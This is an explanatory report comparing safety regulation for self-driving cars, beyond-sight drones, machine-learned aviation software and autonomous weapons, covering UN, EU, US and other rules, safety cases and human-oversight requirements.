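The car must pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as a competent human driver. The draft that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a carmakers' association, quoted in February said "competent and careful human driver", which is a higher bar than the average driver. The draft also required that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance called this unachievable because of hidden objects, unpredictable road users and the physics of braking. That objection is strong if the rule covers every crash involving the car, but weaker if "cause" excludes crashes that no careful driver could have avoided. The draft left much of that question to later analysis.

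According to Holzer's *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*, if a system depends on a person to take over, the car must give a timely warning and check that the person is ready. If there is no such person, the car must reach a safe stop by itself. Passengers in a vehicle without a driver's seat must at least be able to request a stop.

The draft also required a car to stay where it was after a collision until a police officer or similar official told it to move. If the Cruise robotaxi had followed this rule, it would not have pulled over and dragged the pedestrian underneath it. The Alliance objected that help may take a long time to arrive in parts of the United States. A car that waits can block a road, but this is usually less risky than moving without knowing whether someone is underneath.

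Some details of handing over control remain unsettled. In September, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group proposed that a car must break off a handover and stop safely if the person isn't properly engaged when the time runs out. They also want the car to switch off any film or game it provides as soon as the handover begins, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

**Safety management and the safety case.** The manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, which consists of the staff, procedures and records it uses to control risk from design to retirement. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's account of the draft, describes regular internal and external audits. The safety case must include evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer must show that its simulator is credible. Authorities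 can examine the evidence and run their own tests.

**In-service reporting.** Manufacturers must report accidents, critical situations and safety-relevant software faults to the authorities, and regularly state how far and how long their vehicles have driven. These reports could fill the gaps in the mileage that robotaxi companies publish, but only if the authorities make them public.

The reporting rules may also miss some unsafe stops. A car's failure to reach a safe stop when it needs one must be reported. But guidance that SAE proposed in April, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would not require a report just because a car stopped in an unsafe place. On this reading, a robotaxi that stopped in front of a fire station would count as a successful fallback.

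### Which countries the rules bind

Although the two new texts are largely the same, they come under separate treaties with different legal effects.

| | Regulation 157 | Regulation 185 | GTR 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Covers | Level 3 on motorways | Automated driving with or without a driver on call | The same |
| Legal effect | Approvals in countries that apply it | Approvals in countries that apply it | Each country decides what to put into its own law |
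| December 2026 | In force | Not yet in force | Established, but without direct effect |

The parties to the 1958 Agreement include the EU, Britain and Japan, but not the United States, Canada or China. Countries that apply one of its regulations generally accept each other's approvals. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the new rules to enter into force within about a month. That was too early for Regulation 185, because a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gave governments six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties object. A country that objects, or gives notice that it won't apply the regulation yet, is not bound by it.

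The United States and China belong to the 1998 Agreement. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start a domestic process for adopting all or part of a global regulation, and to explain in writing if it decides it can't. China told the UN working party in January that its national rule builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions.

The EU has had its own approval rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. They set an indicative limit for acceptable risk of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Demonstrating that rate by driving would take 30 million hours without a death. The rules let a manufacturer register only 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, and a fleet of that size driving ten hours a day would need about five and a half years to complete those hours.

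The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift that limit in March, but only for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. At that speed, a car braking at 6 m/s² stops in about 6 metres once the brakes take hold. The car must also meet extra requirements, including tests with objects behind bends and at the top and bottom of ramps. The regulation did not lift the limit for robotaxis.

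In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard covers the driving ability of an automated system. Federal safety standards must be objective enough for a manufacturer to determine whether it complies, which is hard to reconcile with a safety case. Sidley believes the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House in February, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace many state rules.

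For now, federal regulators mostly act after something goes wrong, through investigations and recalls. NHTSA also requires companies to report crashes, and in a notice it asked to renew that requirement for three years in a less demanding form. States can restrict where self-driving cars drive, as California did on its freeways.

### The gap around remote assistance

No US federal standard covers how many remote agents a robotaxi company needs, how it must train them or how quickly they must answer, so companies can choose their own staffing levels for now. In July, NHTSA began collecting comments on new voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance may include a chapter titled "Remote Assistance and Operational Oversight", and the comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

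The UN drafters left remote assistance out of the first version of their rules too, as a list of future work published on GlobalAutoRegs shows. A British paper from October lists two kinds of remote support besides remote assistance and remote driving: switching off automated driving until further notice, and monitoring and managing a fleet without driving.

Britain suggests agreeing on definitions first. It may then propose rules on what a car must do when it relies on remote help and doesn't get it. Waymo's cars had this problem during San Francisco's power cut, when they waited for answers at junctions where the traffic lights were out. A rule could require the company to show that its cars won't block a junction if every remote agent is busy.

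The EU's 2022 rules are clearer about the remote operator's role. The operator may intervene but not drive, so the car must keep control. Neither this division of roles nor the UN definitions would have prevented the mistake in Austin, where an agent gave a wrong answer about a school bus and the car acted on it. To prevent such errors, a rule would have to cover the quality of the advice or what a car may do with it.

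Draft UN guidance also allows manufacturers to use remote staff to help a car respond to police instructions. The manufacturer must have a strategy for detecting and following these instructions, but the car need not do all of this alone. When remote staff are involved, an officer who orders a car to stop relies on both the perception system and the radio link.

### Do safety cases let makers set their own bar?

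Critics of safety cases object that the manufacturer chooses the claims, the evidence and often the definition of success. Under the EU's parking rules, for example, the car must avoid the "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies this object, and the tests use one of the same size. If a manufacturer specified a standing child, the tests might not cover a toddler sitting on the ground.

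A safety case can also be badly wrong. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. A 2009 review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork. They left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified. A proper analysis could have found the danger.

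Critics fear that companies will choose the easiest interpretation of the vague wording, while carmakers dislike it because a company that can't tell whether it complies faces a legal risk. The Alliance complains that nobody has defined the competent and careful driver or explained how a manufacturer should prove that its car is as good. It wants measurable tests based on particular scenarios.

Supporters of safety cases reply that fixed tests have a worse weakness on open roads, because a developer can tune a car to pass a known test, and no test list would have included every gap between cones or every way to misread a stopped school bus. In a safety case, the developer must write down its assumptions, so outsiders can challenge them. A single score of 3,000 successes would not have revealed the low-sun gap in the robotaxi example.

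This reply is convincing only if a competent outsider reads the case and can refuse approval. In Europe, an approval authority can refuse it. For valet parking, the authority also sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand extra scenarios, so it could reject a manufacturer's generous choice of object. The Alliance doubts that outside testers have the technical capacity to judge these systems across complex situations. If it is right, authorities need more expertise, or they will tend to accept whatever the manufacturer argues.

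A safety case adds much less when companies certify themselves and nobody else reads it. Regulators could both set fixed limits for common dangers, as Regulation 157 does for vehicles that cut in, and require a safety case for everything the tests leave out.

### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

Drone rules put more weight on where the drone will come down if it fails. In Europe, operators of riskier drone flights commonly use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by JARUS, a group of aviation authorities, and updated to version 2.5 in 2024. The operator starts with the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, then considers the risk of meeting other aircraft. The result is a level from I to VI, which sets how reliable the operation has to be.

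Take a drone up to 3 metres across that flies at no more than 35 metres a second, in airspace with little other traffic. Without further safeguards, SORA gives these results:

| People per square kilometre | Level | Loss of control no more than once in |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | III | 1,000 hours |
| Fewer than 500 | IV | 10,000 hours |
| Fewer than 5,000 | V | 100,000 hours |

If ten times as many people are below, the drone operation is allowed to go out of control only a tenth as often. By the rule of three, an operator would need 3,000 flying hours without a loss of control to demonstrate a rate of one per 1,000 hours, and 300,000 to demonstrate one per 100,000. A parachute can lower the required level because it makes a falling drone less dangerous.

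The operator has to plan what the drone will do if it loses its radio link, such as circle, return or land, and reserve enough airspace for it. If the drone then follows the plan, the operation still counts as under control, even though no one can command the drone.

Containment protects people outside the planned area. The operator adds a buffer on the ground, which in the simplest method is at least as wide as the drone's flying height, so a drone at 100 metres needs at least 100 metres of buffer. Where the neighbouring area is crowded, SORA requires stronger containment, so that no single failure can carry the drone beyond the buffer. A virtual fence that uses the autopilot's satellite position would not meet this requirement, because one wrong position could make both the autopilot and the fence fail. A separate device that cuts the motors might meet it.

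A pilot who can see the drone can steer it away from other aircraft. Beyond visual line of sight, the drone needs a detect-and-avoid system unless the airspace is practically empty. SORA grades these systems by a risk ratio, the collision risk with the system divided by the risk without it. The maximum ratio is 0.66 where other aircraft are rare and 0.1 in busy airspace. For every 30 collisions that would happen without the system, these limits allow about 20 and 3, respectively.

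In the United States, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule called Part 107 requires the pilot of a small drone to keep it in sight unless the agency grants a waiver. In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for flights beyond visual line of sight. It would allow drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) to fly below 400 feet. Companies would declare that their aircraft meet FAA-accepted standards, and the people in charge would mainly give simple commands instead of flying by hand.

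The proposal would require drones to give way to any aircraft that broadcasts its position. Near the busiest airports, they would also have to detect aircraft that don't broadcast. Elsewhere, a crewed aircraft without a transmitter could lose its right of way. Private pilots' groups objected because a drone that relies on broadcasts cannot avoid an aircraft that doesn't broadcast. A drone with a camera could recognise and avoid such an aircraft, but only at short range.

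### Learned software in aircraft

SORA gives little guidance on how to check a neural network. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard for this since 2019. It is called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, and was still a draft at the end of 2025. The first version is limited to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, so it would not cover a drone that kept training itself in flight.

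The draft extends aviation's practice of tracing requirements to cover the data and the model. The developer defines the conditions in which the model will operate, shows that the data cover them, tests the trained model, and then tests it again on the aircraft's computer. Developers often compress a network to fit a smaller chip, which can change its outputs.

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, classes AI by how much authority the human keeps. Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 works with one, and Level 3 covers more independent automation. These levels are unrelated to SAE's levels for cars. EASA's first formal proposal on trustworthy AI, published in November 2025, deals with Levels 1 and 2, where a human can still correct the system. It would therefore cover a system that warns a pilot about a "no entry" sign, but not one that brakes with nobody able to overrule it.

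### Human judgement in American weapons policy

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last rewritten in 2023, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgment before launch by choosing the area, time and type of target, and the directive does not require a person to approve each shot.

The directive requires designers to test the weapon realistically, including against an enemy that adapts and tries to deceive it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. After software changes, the military must check that safety functions still work. The directive sets no minimum number of successful tests, and the public can't see the test results.

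Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Several types are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden missile attack. Those systems protect people who would otherwise have no time to respond, but the Patriot shootings of 2003 show that supervision may not prevent a system from firing at the wrong target when there is so little time.

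The first version of the directive, from 2012, also required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be designed so that, if they lost communications, they would not select a target that an operator had not already chosen. A drone with target lock could therefore continue towards the lorry its operator had marked, but not towards a similar one that the tracker picked up by mistake. Compliance would again depend on perception, because the designers would have to show that the tracker breaks off when its identification of the target is uncertain.

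### Legal reviews and the UN talks

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a country that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Countries carry out these reviews themselves and need no one else's approval. They rarely publish the reviews, so outsiders have even less to examine than with a car's safety case.

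Autonomous weapons are harder to review legally. A lawyer can assess a shell from its blast and accuracy, but to assess a weapon that picks its own targets, the lawyer also needs to know how often it confuses a military lorry with a civilian one, and in what surroundings. If those error rates are uncertain, so is the legal conclusion. Retraining the system on new images can change the error rates, so an earlier review may no longer hold.

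Governments have discussed common rules on autonomous weapons for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their latest mandate was to draw up elements of a possible agreement by the convention's review conference in November 2026. The talks work by consensus, so one government can block a text that nearly all others support. In November 2025, a UN General Assembly committee voted 156 to 5 for a resolution on these weapons, with the United States and Russia among those voting against it.

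Agreed elements would not be binding until governments turned them into a treaty and ratified it. As of December 2026, no treaty specific to autonomous weapons is in force. The general laws of war still apply, and each country decides for itself how much human control those laws require.
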